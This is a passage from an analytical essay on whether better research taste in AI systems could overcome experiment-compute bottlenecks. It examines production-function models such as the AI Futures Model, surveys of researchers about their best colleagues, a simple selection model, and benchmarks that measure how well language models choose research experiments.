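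Alexander concedes that the objection is "directionally correct", but he expects many small gains at constant compute to compound, such as the same researchers thinking faster. He also cites a survey in which most AI researchers said they would work somewhat faster with many AI helpers and the same compute. But faster thinking and more helpers are gains in labor, and when ρ is negative, each further gain in labor adds less. To get past the limit set by compute, AI systems have to judge experiments better than people do, which the survey did not cover.

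Davidson gives a more general reason to doubt that the ceiling applies to better researchers. In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, he points out that economists' estimates of ρ describe what happens when companies take on more workers, whereas AI could also supply smarter ones. The algebra supports him, because when q equals 1, the labor form and both versions of the yield form reduce to F(K, L). A study that varies the number of ordinary workers therefore fits all three equally well, and the ceiling it implies is the ceiling for researchers of present quality. Weighting workers by their pay doesn't help distinguish the forms, because it assumes the labor form. Davidson's point removes evidence against the yield form, but it isn't evidence that the yield form is correct.

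### Coding inside the formula, taste outside it

In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues replaced the earlier forecast's guessed speedups with equations that represent judgment with a separate term for taste. In a footnote, they criticize an earlier model by Davidson and a co-author for converting every improvement into a number of parallel workers, which they call "a much less natural unit" than the quality of taste.

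The first step adds up coding labor. Coding consists of many tasks, and the labor on each is human labor plus AI labor. AI labor on a task is the compute assigned to it multiplied by the AI system's efficiency at that task. This efficiency is zero until AI systems can do the task, and then it rises with their capability.

The model combines the tasks using a CES function with ρ = −2, which makes them strong complements. If AI labor became unlimited on 90% of coding tasks and the humans moved to the remaining 10%, total coding labor would rise only about 32-fold.

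The next step discounts both inputs for working in parallel. Coding labor enters with an exponent of about 0.5, so a hundred times as much of it counts as a tenfold speedup in coding. Experiment compute enters with an exponent of about 0.65, so ten times as much compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. A second CES function then gives experiment throughput, X:

X = [α(K^0.65)^ρ + (1−α)(L^0.5)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ about −0.155

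Here L stands for coding labor only. Multiplying throughput by research taste, T, gives research effort:

research effort = T × X

Software efficiency, A, then grows at a rate proportional to T × X × A^(−β), as in the Jones-style equation above. Better software makes AI systems better at coding and at choosing experiments, and the loop repeats.

Researcher quality therefore enters the equation in two places. Coding skill raises L inside the brackets, as in the labor form, but even unlimited coding skill cannot raise output above T × α^(1/ρ) × K^0.65. Taste multiplies the whole expression, so better taste raises that ceiling.

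The model launched with these values at the end of December 2025. The modelers corrected their charts on January 8, 2026, and the corrected forecast has coding automation arriving slightly later and a slightly slower takeoff after it. The ceiling, which is the pace of research with unlimited coding labor, is one of their least certain quantities. Their 90% range for it runs from 2.0 to 201, presumably in multiples of today's pace.

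An α of 0.63 gives a ceiling of about 20, the geometric midpoint of that range. The table uses this α and the exponents above, and every row starts from K = L = T = 1.

| Change | Research effort |
|---|---|
| 100 times as much coding labor | 2.1 |
| 10,000 times as much coding labor | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 times as much coding labor | 6.0 |
| Unlimited coding labor | 20 |
| 10 times as much experiment compute | 2.5 |
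| Taste of the 99.9th percentile instead of the median | 3.7 |

In this formula, replacing median research taste with that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile raises research effort nearly as much as multiplying coding labor by ten thousand. The result depends heavily on where taste enters the formula. If the same factor of 3.7 multiplied coding labor instead, research effort would rise by a factor of only 1.3, and if it multiplied experiment compute, by a factor of 1.7.

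Doubling taste doubles research effort, which is more than a project would gain by doubling both its coders and its experiment compute. With exponents of 0.5 and 0.65, doubling both would raise throughput about 1.5 times.

The difference is defensible because two experiments run side by side may duplicate each other, and nobody can use the result of one to design the other. A single experiment chosen twice as well has neither problem. But the modelers assume this advantage when they put taste outside the brackets, and if they are wrong, none of their other parameters can correct the error.

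Kwa suspects that coding ability and research taste may be two ends of one spectrum that runs from small tasks to large ones. An engineer who decides how to test a function makes a small research decision, and a researcher who plans a quarter's experiments makes a large one. If so, the line between the inner and outer terms is arbitrary, yet the ceiling limits only the skills on the inner side.

### Putting people and AI systems on one scale

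The modelers assume that taste among a project's researchers follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by the same factor. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, has a taste of 3.70. The factor is therefore about 1.53 per standard deviation.

The modelers place AI systems on the same scale and measure their capability in effective compute, which is the training compute that today's methods would need to produce an equally capable system. Each tenfold increase in effective compute moves an AI system up by the same number of standard deviations, so its taste grows as a power of effective compute.

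The modelers set the rate by looking at how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on a variety of metrics, so it relies on an analogy with other skills. Under Kokotajlo's settings, AI systems match the median company researcher's taste at about the time they speed up coding tenfold, which sounded about right to him.

The project's overall taste is an average across its researchers. AI systems replace only the researchers whose taste is below theirs. The next table applies this rule to the lognormal distribution, assuming the AI system's taste takes the place of each replaced researcher's in the average.

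| AI system's position among researchers | AI system's taste | Project's average taste |
|---|---|---|
| No AI system | – | 1.09 |
| One standard deviation below the median | 0.65 | 1.11 |
| At the median | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| One standard deviation above | 1.53 | 1.59 |
| Two standard deviations above | 2.33 | 2.34 |
| 99.9th percentile | 3.70 | 3.70 |

An AI system as good as the median researcher raises the project's average research taste only 12% above that of an all-human project. Once the AI system is about two standard deviations above the median, the whole project in effect relies on its taste, and any further improvement raises the average by almost as much. This agrees with the sceptics' point about timing, since most of the benefit of AI taste in the model arrives after AI systems have passed most of the project's researchers.

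### Stretching the scale beyond people

Kwa asked whether the scale makes sense far above the human range. A superintelligent AI researcher in this model is three times as far above the median as the top human researcher. If the top human is at the 99.9th percentile, the AI is about nine standard deviations above the median and has a taste of 3.7³, or about 50. Kwa wrote that he had "no idea" whether such a system could find research ideas 50 times as good. Human data cannot settle the question, because a bell curve puts only about one person in nine billion billion beyond nine standard deviations.

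Lifland replied that the full model includes upper limits on taste, so its growth falls below the exponential path far from the human range. He considers the exponential a good approximation near that range, and offered some evidence from a survey with 12 responses. If the lognormal shape is right, a step of one standard deviation should multiply taste by the same factor near the top as in the middle.

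He compared the gain per step between the 90th percentile and the top researcher with that between the median and the top. The median ratio was 1.01 if the respondents had a population of 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind. Lifland advised taking this with "a huge grain of salt". Even at face value, the result supports the shape only for the first three standard deviations, and a software intelligence explosion would depend on what happens above them.

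Kwa also doubted that a project's taste should be calculated by averaging over its researchers. A few top researchers can set the direction for a whole company, so they probably contribute more than their share of the headcount. In his example, averaging gives the top 0.3% of researchers a contribution of only 0.3% times 3.7, about the same as 1% of the staff at median taste.

Other ways of averaging give different baselines. If a company of a thousand divided its experiment compute in proportion to taste, its effective taste would be 1.31 instead of 1.09. If its best researcher chose every experiment, its effective taste would be about 3.7. In the second case, an AI system would not improve the company's taste until it had better taste than that researcher. Modeling leadership realistically would therefore delay the predicted benefit of AI taste, but would not reduce the growth that follows.

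Lifland agreed that a different aggregation rule would be a simple improvement, one his team had planned to make but ran out of time for. He thought a more realistic treatment would be complicated because it would need a separate compute budget for every person and AI system. The model also leaves out the possibility that human and AI judgment complement each other, so that a mixed team chooses better than humans or AIs alone.

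Kwa was still unsure about throughput. The modelers set its parameters by asking about human researchers with ten times the compute or unlimited labor. A superhuman researcher might learn to run each experiment with less compute, or to coordinate parallel work with less waste. Kwa wasn't sure whether this would differ from better taste.

In the model's terms, it would. Cheaper experiments mean a larger K inside the brackets, better coordination raises the exponents, and taste stays outside the brackets. Lifland agreed that AI systems should ideally have different penalties for parallel work than humans do. He also writes in the post that the model leaves out an effect that supports the same conclusion. Like Davidson, he thinks projects with abundant labor could move toward research that needs less compute.

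Kwa later built a forecasting model with 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), he writes that current trends would probably still produce extremely powerful AI even without superhuman research taste. He attributes the larger model's fast forecasts to full coding automation and superhuman taste.

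### Taste as something learned and lost

All of these exchanges treat taste as an ability whose level is set by an AI system's effective compute. Oliver Sourbut, who writes about exploration in AI, objected to this in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog. He describes taste as a learned and only partly general sense of which experiments will be informative. In his view, people acquire it by running experiments, or second-hand from textbooks and colleagues.

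Research taste also becomes outdated. Some lessons learned on small models fail on large ones, and as the field advances, a researcher's old instincts gradually lose their advantage over trial and error. Sourbut therefore treats taste as a stock that researchers build up through experiments and that depreciates as the field progresses.

The stock can be written as a simple equation. Let a project gain ε units of taste from each unit of experiment throughput, where ε is its sample efficiency, meaning how much it learns from a given amount of experience. Let it lose a fraction d of its taste for each unit of progress, and let progress equal T × X. Then

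change in T = εX − d × (T × X) × T

and taste settles where the two terms balance, at

T = √(ε/d)

Throughput X cancels out because a project that runs twice as many experiments learns twice as fast but also moves the field along twice as fast, so its old lessons go out of date sooner. Its taste therefore depends only on how efficiently it learns and how well its lessons carry over to new conditions. Doubling taste takes a fourfold increase in ε or a fourfold reduction in d.

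Compute then limits research effort again. If a project has fixed experiment compute and unlimited coding labor, experiment throughput X rises to its maximum, taste T stays at √(ε/d), and research effort can't exceed the product of the two. If taste instead went stale at a constant rate per year, T would be proportional to X, so compute would directly limit taste as well as the number of experiments. In either case, an AI system can't keep raising its taste by thinking more or running more copies of itself. It has to get better at learning from experiments or learn lessons that last longer.

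Another reader of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* drew a more hopeful conclusion from the same premise. If coding tools let researchers run many more experiments, those researchers get feedback sooner and should develop judgment faster. The reader asked whether the model captures this. As Kwa summarizes it, the model doesn't, because it holds the distribution of human taste fixed and makes AI taste depend only on effective compute. Under the equation above, the gain would be temporary, since researchers would reach the same settled level of taste sooner.

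### Where an AI system could get its taste

An AI system can learn from a company's records of its experiments, including failed ones that were never published, and from interviews with its best researchers. A system trained on these records would absorb in weeks what a person picks up over a career. Sourbut accepts that textbooks and interviews could provide a meaningful head start, but objects that they add to the system's knowledge once and don't increase the rate at which it gains more. Records describe past models, and the faster research moves, the sooner they become a poor guide to the next ones. Much of what a good researcher knows also never gets written down.

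Copies could keep supplying an AI system with experience, because developers could train it on what every copy has seen. A person learns mainly from the experiments she runs or hears about. Kokotajlo makes a similar point in the post. He thinks that if AI systems learn too slowly from too little data, learning from the whole fleet of deployed agents might compensate. Pooling raises ε, because the entire project, instead of one team, learns from each result. But colleagues at a company already share results, so the gain is smaller than a comparison with a lone researcher suggests. It is also a one-time gain, because sharing can't increase once the whole project learns from every result.

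Longer thought before each experiment might partly replace experience. An AI system could draft a thousand proposals and run only the best. If the value of proposals follows a bell curve, the best of a thousand is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million about 4.9. Going from one proposal to a thousand therefore gains about twice as much as going from a thousand to a million. Refining a draft can do better than starting over each time, and Sourbut says he is unsure how sharply the returns fall. But the system also has to recognize the best proposal, which takes the same judgment it is trying to improve.

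This leaves sample efficiency, the only one of these routes with no obvious limit. A system that learned from one failed run what a person learns from ten would have better taste on the same compute, and it could keep its judgment current as the field changed. Kokotajlo considers data efficiency and continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training, the two most plausible limitations of current AI. In a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog, he guessed that developers might mostly solve continual learning by 2029 or 2030, but said he was very uncertain.

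If sample efficiency improved in step with effective compute, Sourbut's account and the AI Futures Model would largely agree. Taste would rise as a power of effective compute, as the modelers assume, and forecasts would change little if they accounted for taste being learned from experiments. Sourbut expects sample efficiency and effective compute to improve at different rates, partly because improvements in effective compute are easier to verify. A developer who thinks she has made training more efficient can check with a few runs. To find out whether a new system learns better judgment from experience, she has to let it choose experiments for a while and see what it discovers, which uses the compute that better taste is supposed to save.

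## How much the choice of experiments can matter

Better judgment can help a company learn more from its compute only if experiments differ a lot in value and researchers can spot some of the good ones in advance. AI 2027 describes a typical month in which research teams share the compute left over from the main training run. Each team does about one small training run a week, and its members debug with even smaller runs in between. At every step someone has to decide what to try, how to test it and when to give up on it.

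### Ways to learn more from the same compute

*TastyBench*, a proposal for measuring research taste in language models, describes taste as a "compute efficiency multiplier", because a model that picks the right experiment learns more from less compute. Saponati's *what if we make research compute-bound?* lists everyday decisions involved, such as whether a baseline is fair, whether a result is noise and when to abandon a line of work.

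Good researchers propose better candidates to test. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared a 56-layer image classifier with a 20-layer one and found that the deeper network did worse even on the images it had trained on. Overfitting could not explain this, because an overfitted network does well on its training images and badly on new ones. The deeper network could in principle have matched the shallower one by copying its layers and having the extra layers pass their input through unchanged, so the problem had to lie in the training process. The team added connections that let signals skip layers, then trained networks of up to 152 layers. A random search through possible designs could have used far more compute before it found that change.

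Choosing among candidate experiments matters because most of them fail. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) tested many published changes to the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, in a single shared setup and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. But the right question can lead to large gains. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) questioned the common practice of using most extra compute for bigger models. They trained over 400 models to find the best balance between model size and training data. Their 70-billion-parameter model then outperformed a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind had trained with the same amount of compute.

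Test design affects how much researchers can learn from a fixed number of runs. Suppose a researcher has nine runs to tune two settings, and only one of the settings matters. A three-by-three grid tests three values of the important setting, while nine random combinations test nine. Bergstra and Bengio made this argument in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* (2012). Researchers can also make each test smaller. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) found a way to set up networks so that the best settings for a small model carry over to a large one. They tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter model using experiments on a 40-million-parameter one, and the search used 7% as much compute as the final training run.

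Stopping failures early saves compute too. A method called successive halving starts many runs, stops the worse half, doubles the training time of the rest and repeats. With 64 candidates and a full run of 64 units, it uses 448 units of compute, about a ninth of the 4,096 needed to finish every run. But it can stop a run that would have done well later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) found small networks that began to perform well on unseen examples only long after they had memorized their training examples. A researcher watching the early curves would have stopped training them.

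Finally, a company gains nothing from a run that its researchers misread. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) tuned an old type of network as carefully as newer designs, and it outperformed them. Some of the apparent progress had come from uneven tuning, so anyone who built on the newer designs was using compute to follow up a mistaken result.

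The gains from these skills overlap, so multiplying them can overstate the total. For example, researchers who start fewer bad runs have less compute to save by stopping runs early. AI 2027 multiplied the gains for a superhuman AI researcher, using factors of 1.5 to 3 for better debugging and early stopping, 1.5 to 3 for smaller experiments, and 1.5 to 5 for better taste, among others. The result was a 417-fold speedup, which Kokotajlo and Lifland thought felt too high, and they forecast a 25-fold speedup instead. In March 2024, Davidson and colleagues asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies to imagine 30 AI copies of each colleague working 30 times as fast. Asked directly about the overall effect, they expected AI progress to go about 5 times as fast on average, with answers from 1.5 to 20, but their estimates for the separate mechanisms multiplied to about 14.

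Even with the overlap, AI research offers more of these savings than most industries. In Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, Davidson points out that a washing machine factory has no clear equivalent of running a smaller experiment. He gives this as a reason to distrust estimates of ρ from manufacturing.

### A simple model of selection

A simplified model illustrates how much of the gain comes from judgment and how much from having more candidates. In it, a company has a long list of possible experiments and enough compute to run a tenth of them. Each has a true value that nobody knows until the run finishes, and these values follow a bell curve. A researcher forecasts the value of every candidate, and the company runs the 10% with the highest forecasts. Let r be the correlation between the forecasts and the true values (unrelated to the r in Eth and Davidson's feedback loop). If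 r is 0, the forecasts are no better than chance, and if r is 1, they are perfect.

The top tenth of a bell curve lies on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. Part of any high forecast is error, however, so a candidate whose forecast is one standard deviation above average has a true value only r standard deviations above average. The experiments that the company runs therefore beat the average candidate by

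1.755 × r standard deviations.

Doubling the accuracy of the forecasts from r = 0.3 to r = 0.6 doubles the gain from 0.53 to 1.05, with no extra compute. Perfect foresight gives a gain of 1.755, so a researcher who already has an r of 0.6 can increase the gain by at most two thirds.

A researcher with weak judgment (r = 0.3) would pick the better of two random candidates about 60% of the time, compared with 70% at r = 0.6. Baig, Joren and Benton estimate that experienced AI safety researchers can tell 77% of the time which proposals their peers prefer, but that is agreement about ideas, and the peers could be wrong about the results.

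The doubling also applies only to the gain over an average candidate. If the average candidate's value is one standard deviation above zero, raising r from 0.3 to 0.6 increases the total value of a run from 1.53 to 2.05 standard deviations, or by about a third.

### More candidates or better judgment

Extra labor also raises the yield of experiments by supplying more candidates to choose from, but the gain grows slowly. If the company runs one experiment and judges candidates perfectly, the one it chooses is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean with 10 candidates and 3.24 with 1,000, so having 100 times as many candidates only about doubles the gain.

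Imperfect judgment reduces both figures to r times their size. A researcher with an r of 0.6 gains 0.92 standard deviations by choosing among 10 candidates, while one with an r of 0.3 needs 1,000 candidates to gain 0.97.

*Pseudocode for the model* describes an early simulation in which a team with taste T draws T experiments at random from a pool of 10,000 and runs the best one. The best experiment is the one with the largest expected gain in algorithmic efficiency per week of design, coding and analysis, so one with a modest gain that takes little staff time can rank above one with a larger gain that takes months. This appears to be the simulation that Lifland coded in early 2024, which AI 2027 mentions in its appendix.

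Every team in this simulation recognizes the best of its draws, so ten teams with a taste of 10 could match one team with a taste of 100 by pooling their ideas. Higher quality raises the value of each run, but more ordinary labor can substitute for it. The labor form therefore describes the choice of experiments fairly well if good ideas are scarce but easy to recognize. If good ideas are hard to recognize, extra ideas from ordinary researchers add much less, and the yield form fits better.

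### When a few experiments carry most of the value

A bell curve probably understates how much experiments differ in value. The values may be heavy-tailed, meaning that a few experiments account for most of the total, so the simulation above draws them from a lognormal distribution. If each standard deviation multiplies an experiment's value by about 7.4, the best tenth of the candidates holds 76% of the total value. Here, r is now the correlation between the forecasts and the logarithms of the values.

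| Share of candidates run | Bell curve, r = 0.3 | Bell curve, r = 0.6 | Bell curve, r = 1 | Heavy tail, r = 0.3 | Heavy tail, r = 0.6 | Heavy tail, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 1.76 | 2.5× | 4.7× | 7.6× |
| 1 in 100 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 2.67 | 4.2× | 13× | 37× |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.01 | 2.02 | 3.37 | 6.4× | 29× | 138× |

The bell-curve columns give the value of the chosen experiments in standard deviations above the average candidate, and the heavy-tail columns give it as a multiple of the average candidate's value.

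With heavy tails, labor and judgment each make the other more valuable. If a company with fixed compute drafts 100 times as many candidate experiments, and so runs one in 1,000 instead of one in 10, the value of each run rises by a factor of 2.6 at r = 0.3 and 6.3 at r = 0.6. Under the bell curve, the gain rises by a factor of 1.9 at any r. Judgment is also worth more when there are more candidates. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.6 multiplies the value of a run by 1.9 when the company runs one candidate in 10, and by 4.6 when it runs one in 1,000. So if AI labor produces many more candidates, good judgment could become more valuable than it is today.

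The model also limits the gains from better choosing. A company that runs one candidate in 100 can do at most 100 times as well as one that picks at random, because it can't capture more than all the value on the list. Even in the bottom row, going from an r of 0.6 to perfect foresight multiplies the value of a run by less than 5. If AI could exceed the best human experiment selection by a factor of 1,000, as Kokotajlo and Lifland claim, most of that factor would have to come from better candidates or tests that use less compute, rather than from choosing better from the kind of list that people write now.

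### What researchers say about their best colleagues

Nobody has measured r for researchers at AI companies, so forecasters have relied on researchers' own estimates. Between November 2024 and March 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed friends who were current or former researchers or engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. As AI 2027 paraphrases the question, they asked how much faster research would go if everyone in the company were as good as the best person there, rather than as good as the median one. The median of the eight answers was a factor of 6.25, compared with the 4 that Kokotajlo and Lifland had guessed beforehand. For the choice of experiments alone, the median answer was 3.25.

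A real company already has some of its best people, so the forecasters assumed that going from today's staff to one made up entirely of the best people would give half of this gain on a logarithmic scale. Their estimate is therefore the square root of 6.25, or 2.5, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 5.

The survey answer of 3.25 looks hard to reach in the selection model if the value of experiments follows a bell curve. Even if the best researchers had perfect foresight, the median researcher's r could be no higher than 0.31. If the values have heavy tails and researchers run one candidate in 100, an r of 0.6 already yields 3.1 times as much as an r of 0.3. The survey answer is therefore believable if a few experiments matter far more than the rest.

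For the later AI Futures Model, the forecasters had the 12-response survey that Lifland cited in support of its lognormal scale. The AI Futures Project defines the gap it needs as the ratio of top to median researchers' "value per selected experiment". This definition is much closer to the yield form than a question about how fast research would go. The model's value of 3.70 is close to the first survey's 3.25.

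The implications of any such answer depend on the size of the group the top researcher is drawn from. The best of 1,000 people is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the median, and the best of 100 is 2.51 above. An answer of 3.25 therefore means that each standard deviation multiplies taste by 1.44 if the top researcher is the best of 1,000, and by 1.60 if they are the best of 100. In the model, a superintelligent researcher is nine standard deviations above the median, which gives a taste 26 times the median at the first rate and 69 times at the second.

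Both samples are tiny, and the people in the first were friends of the forecasters and may share their outlook. There are also reasons to expect the answers to be too high. A company's best researchers often get the most compute and the most promising projects, so their colleagues may credit them with results that came partly from those resources. Luck also matters when the values of experiments are heavy-tailed. Someone who happened to run one hugely successful experiment will look like the best judge in the company but would not repeat that success every year.

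Respondents may also have answered a different question from the one the forecasters had in mind. In a survey of AI usage, METR (2026) separates the speed at which people finish tasks from the value of what they produce, and warns that speed measures are probably biased upward. But it finds value "more opaque and harder for respondents to think about". The person who ran a similar survey, on how much AI assistance speeds up research, thought that at least two respondents had not understood the difference between faster labor and faster progress. With the same confusion, people could have answered "sixfold" to the question about top colleagues when they meant only that the best engineers finish their work six times as fast.

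### What a sixfold speedup implies

Taken at face value, a sixfold speedup is hard to fit into the labor form. Measure labor and compute so that both equal 1 at a company where everyone is a median researcher, and set α to 0.5 and ρ to −0.2. If each top researcher counts as q median ones, the speedup is 6 when

0.5 + 0.5 × q^(−0.2) = 6^(−0.2) = 0.699

so q^(−0.2) must be 0.398, and q is about 100. At ρ = −0.4, the right-hand side becomes 6^(−0.4) = 0.488. That is less than the 0.5 that compute contributes alone, so no value of q is large enough. The compute ceiling is 5.7, and replacing every median researcher with an unlimited number of median researchers would still fall short of what eight people expected from their best colleagues.

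Before the survey came out, Davidson cited the sixfold figure as evidence that smarter researchers have a very big effect, and concluded in Forethought's note that ρ should be higher than economists' estimates. Raising ρ makes the labor form easier to accept, since at ρ = 0 each top researcher has to count as only 36 median ones. But a single survey answer can't determine both ρ and q. A forecaster who prefers the whole-output form can keep ρ at −0.4, set q to 6 and fit the answer equally well.

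The calculation also depends on two assumptions that the survey does not support. One is that labor and compute matter equally (α = 0.5) at an all-median company. Davidson defended that value for today's companies, whose staff are better than the median. If today's staff are midway between all-median and all-best on a logarithmic scale, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed, then research at the all-median company is short of labor, and better people help it more.

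The other assumption is the value of α. In an informal Slack poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that they would work at 60% of their current speed with a tenth of the compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for researchers at the leading companies, whose work uses more compute. To match 40%, α has to be about 0.40 at ρ = 0, 0.34 at ρ = −0.2 and 0.29 at ρ = −0.4.

| Assumptions | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
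|---|---|---|---|
| All-median company as the starting point, α = 0.5 | 36 | 100 | No number suffices |
| Today's staff as the starting point, α = 0.5 | 36 | 38 | 47 |
| All-median company as the starting point, α matched to the 40% figure | 20 | 22 | 25 |

Each entry is the number of median researchers that one top researcher must equal, in the labor form, for a company of only top researchers to work six times as fast as a company of only median ones.

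So the labor form can fit the sixfold answer even at ρ = −0.4, if a top researcher does the work of 25 to 50 median ones. It's unclear whether anyone does the work of 25 colleagues who passed the same hiring process. Very high pay for top researchers doesn't settle this, because a company would also pay a great deal for someone who made all its experiments more valuable.

The March 2024 survey provides a cross-check with a scenario in which there are 30 copies of everyone, each working 30 times as fast, for 900 times as much labor. With α = 0.5, the labor form predicts a speedup of 10 at ρ = −0.2 and 4.8 at ρ = −0.4. The five respondents expected a speedup of about 5 for AI progress overall. AI 2027 doubles this to about 10 for software because growth in training compute accounts for roughly half of current progress. These answers fit the labor form well and suggest that researchers expect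 compute to limit what ordinary labor can add. By comparison, a sixfold gain from better colleagues alone looks very large. Either better researchers contribute something that more labor doesn't, or the eight respondents overestimated their best colleagues.

The compute-multiplying version of the yield form doesn't resolve this. It matches the labor form at this starting point, so it would also need a q of 100 for a sixfold speedup at ρ = −0.2. At ρ = −0.4 no q would be enough, because a shortage of labor caps the gain. A sixfold speedup implies a q of 6 only in the whole-output version.

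The survey's breakdown suggests a mixture of the two effects. If 3.25 of the 6.25 comes from choosing experiments and multiplies the whole output, the remaining factor of 1.9 comes from engineering and other skills that count as labor. With α = 0.5, a top engineer then needs to do the work of about four or five median engineers, whether ρ is −0.2 or −0.4. That is a plausible gap, which is a point in favor of the AI Futures Model, since it separates taste from coding in the same way. But this result depends on the same eight people having separated the two skills correctly.

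## How well AI systems choose experiments

The surveys compare researchers with one another. A forecaster who assumes that better researchers get more from each unit of experiment compute also needs to know how well AI systems choose experiments and how fast they are improving. Since late 2025, several groups have tried to measure this, some by giving models written proposals to compare and others by letting models run the experiments they chose. The results depend heavily on the kind of test.

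### Judging written proposals

TastyBench, from December 2025, was an early attempt to test how well models judge research ideas. It used 38 papers from early 2024 on improving language models with reinforcement learning, ranked by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. Each model read short descriptions of the ideas, without results, and ranked them by repeatedly picking the better of two. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, all leading models at the time, did about equally badly at reproducing the citation ranking.

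The team treated a correlation of 0.525 as a rough minimum for superhuman taste. This was the score of a model that could read each paper's full introduction and methods, which often discuss the results. The tested models scored lower, so the team was confident that they lacked superhuman taste. It did not claim that they were worse than people, partly because citations are a flawed measure of a paper's value. It also reported no human score for comparison.

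*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) provides a human baseline. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 research proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. Ten AI safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model has to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

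To estimate how well a person would do, Baig and colleagues compared these preferences with the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the first researcher. The preferences and scores agreed on 77% of the 85 pairs that could be compared. A stricter check, which required another researcher to have scored both proposals, found 83% agreement but covered only 50 pairs.

The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%, and it was the only one to beat guessing by more than luck could easily explain. Scores did not rise with release date. Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025, got 56%, while two leading models from July 2026, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, got 51% and 48%. With so few pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, enough to hide a slow improvement. Fable 5 did better with more time to think, rising from 48% at its lowest effort setting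 to 60% at its highest.

### Why accuracy on proposals is not yield

If the selection model above applies to these scores, Fable 5's 60% corresponds to an r of about 0.31 and the experts' 77% to about 0.75. A company that ran the tenth of its candidates ranked highest would then gain 0.54 standard deviations if Fable 5 did the ranking and 1.32 if the experts did.

But that conversion holds only for random pairs, and the pairs in the benchmark are easy because one researcher saw a clear difference between the two proposals. Before any discussion or filtering, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A company often has to choose between proposals that look about equally good, and both people and models would do worse on those.

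The models also chose from a fixed list that Opus 4.6 had written. The researcher whose preference counted as the right answer gave the top mark to only 2 of the benchmark's 50 proposals. A system could be good at picking the better of two mediocre ideas and still never think of an experiment worth running.

Nobody ran the proposals, so the right answers are the raters' opinions, about 40% of which came from one researcher. A model with better judgment than the raters would lose a point whenever it disagreed with them. A test of this kind can therefore show that a model's judgment is as good as the raters', but not that it is better.

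Models may also share errors, which affects where quality belongs in the production function. Suppose 101 AI judges each pick the better proposal 60% of the time and make independent mistakes. A majority vote would be right about 98% of the time, so a company could make up for weak judgment by running more copies, much as the labor form assumes. If the judges all make the same mistakes, the vote is right 60% of the time no matter how many copies vote, so only a better judge would improve the choice.

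Many models seem to share some errors. Models tended to favor whichever proposal answered the prompt more directly, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same prompt, hiding that prompt improved their accuracy by 17 percentage points. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Ziyu Chen and two co-authors, 2026) found that strong models produce reasonable ideas, but that these ideas span a narrower range than people's and differ systematically from human taste.

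*IdeaTaste* (2026) offers evidence against the idea that models depart from human taste because they see opportunities that people miss. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that people in the same four fields published in 2026. The models took up the same tasks and methods as people did but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. In blinded reviews, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human papers on presentation and furthest behind on expected success. They gave the lowest ratings to proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper. However, nobody tested the ideas, and human reviewers may undervalue unfamiliar approaches.

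### Choosing the next step

*When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic in June 2026, tested a smaller and more frequent decision, which is what to do next in a research session. Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, and picked 129 moments where the researcher had taken a detour before getting back on track. Claude models were given the work up to each of those moments and suggested a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better.

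Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview, from April 2026, won 64%. Anthropic chose these moments because the human's choice had room for improvement, so 64% is not a general win rate over human researchers. Anthropic says that the comparison isn't like-for-like. It reports in a footnote that the models won about 20% of the time on 127 other moments, where the researcher's move was already strong.

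Assuming the 20% applies to Mythos Preview, the two figures together imply that the model would match its human colleagues overall only if about 68% of all decisions were detours. Anthropic does not report the true share, but researchers at a leading company probably take detours less often than that.

The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, because every model was tested on the same moments. But the judge comes from the same family as the models it assesses, so it may favor steps that only Claude models would rate as sensible. Nobody carried out the suggested steps, either.

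### Letting AI systems test their own ideas

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix known flaws in small language models, such as agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, saw its scores on several safety benchmarks and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

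For seven of the ten flaws, the team also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had up to eight hours to develop each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so.

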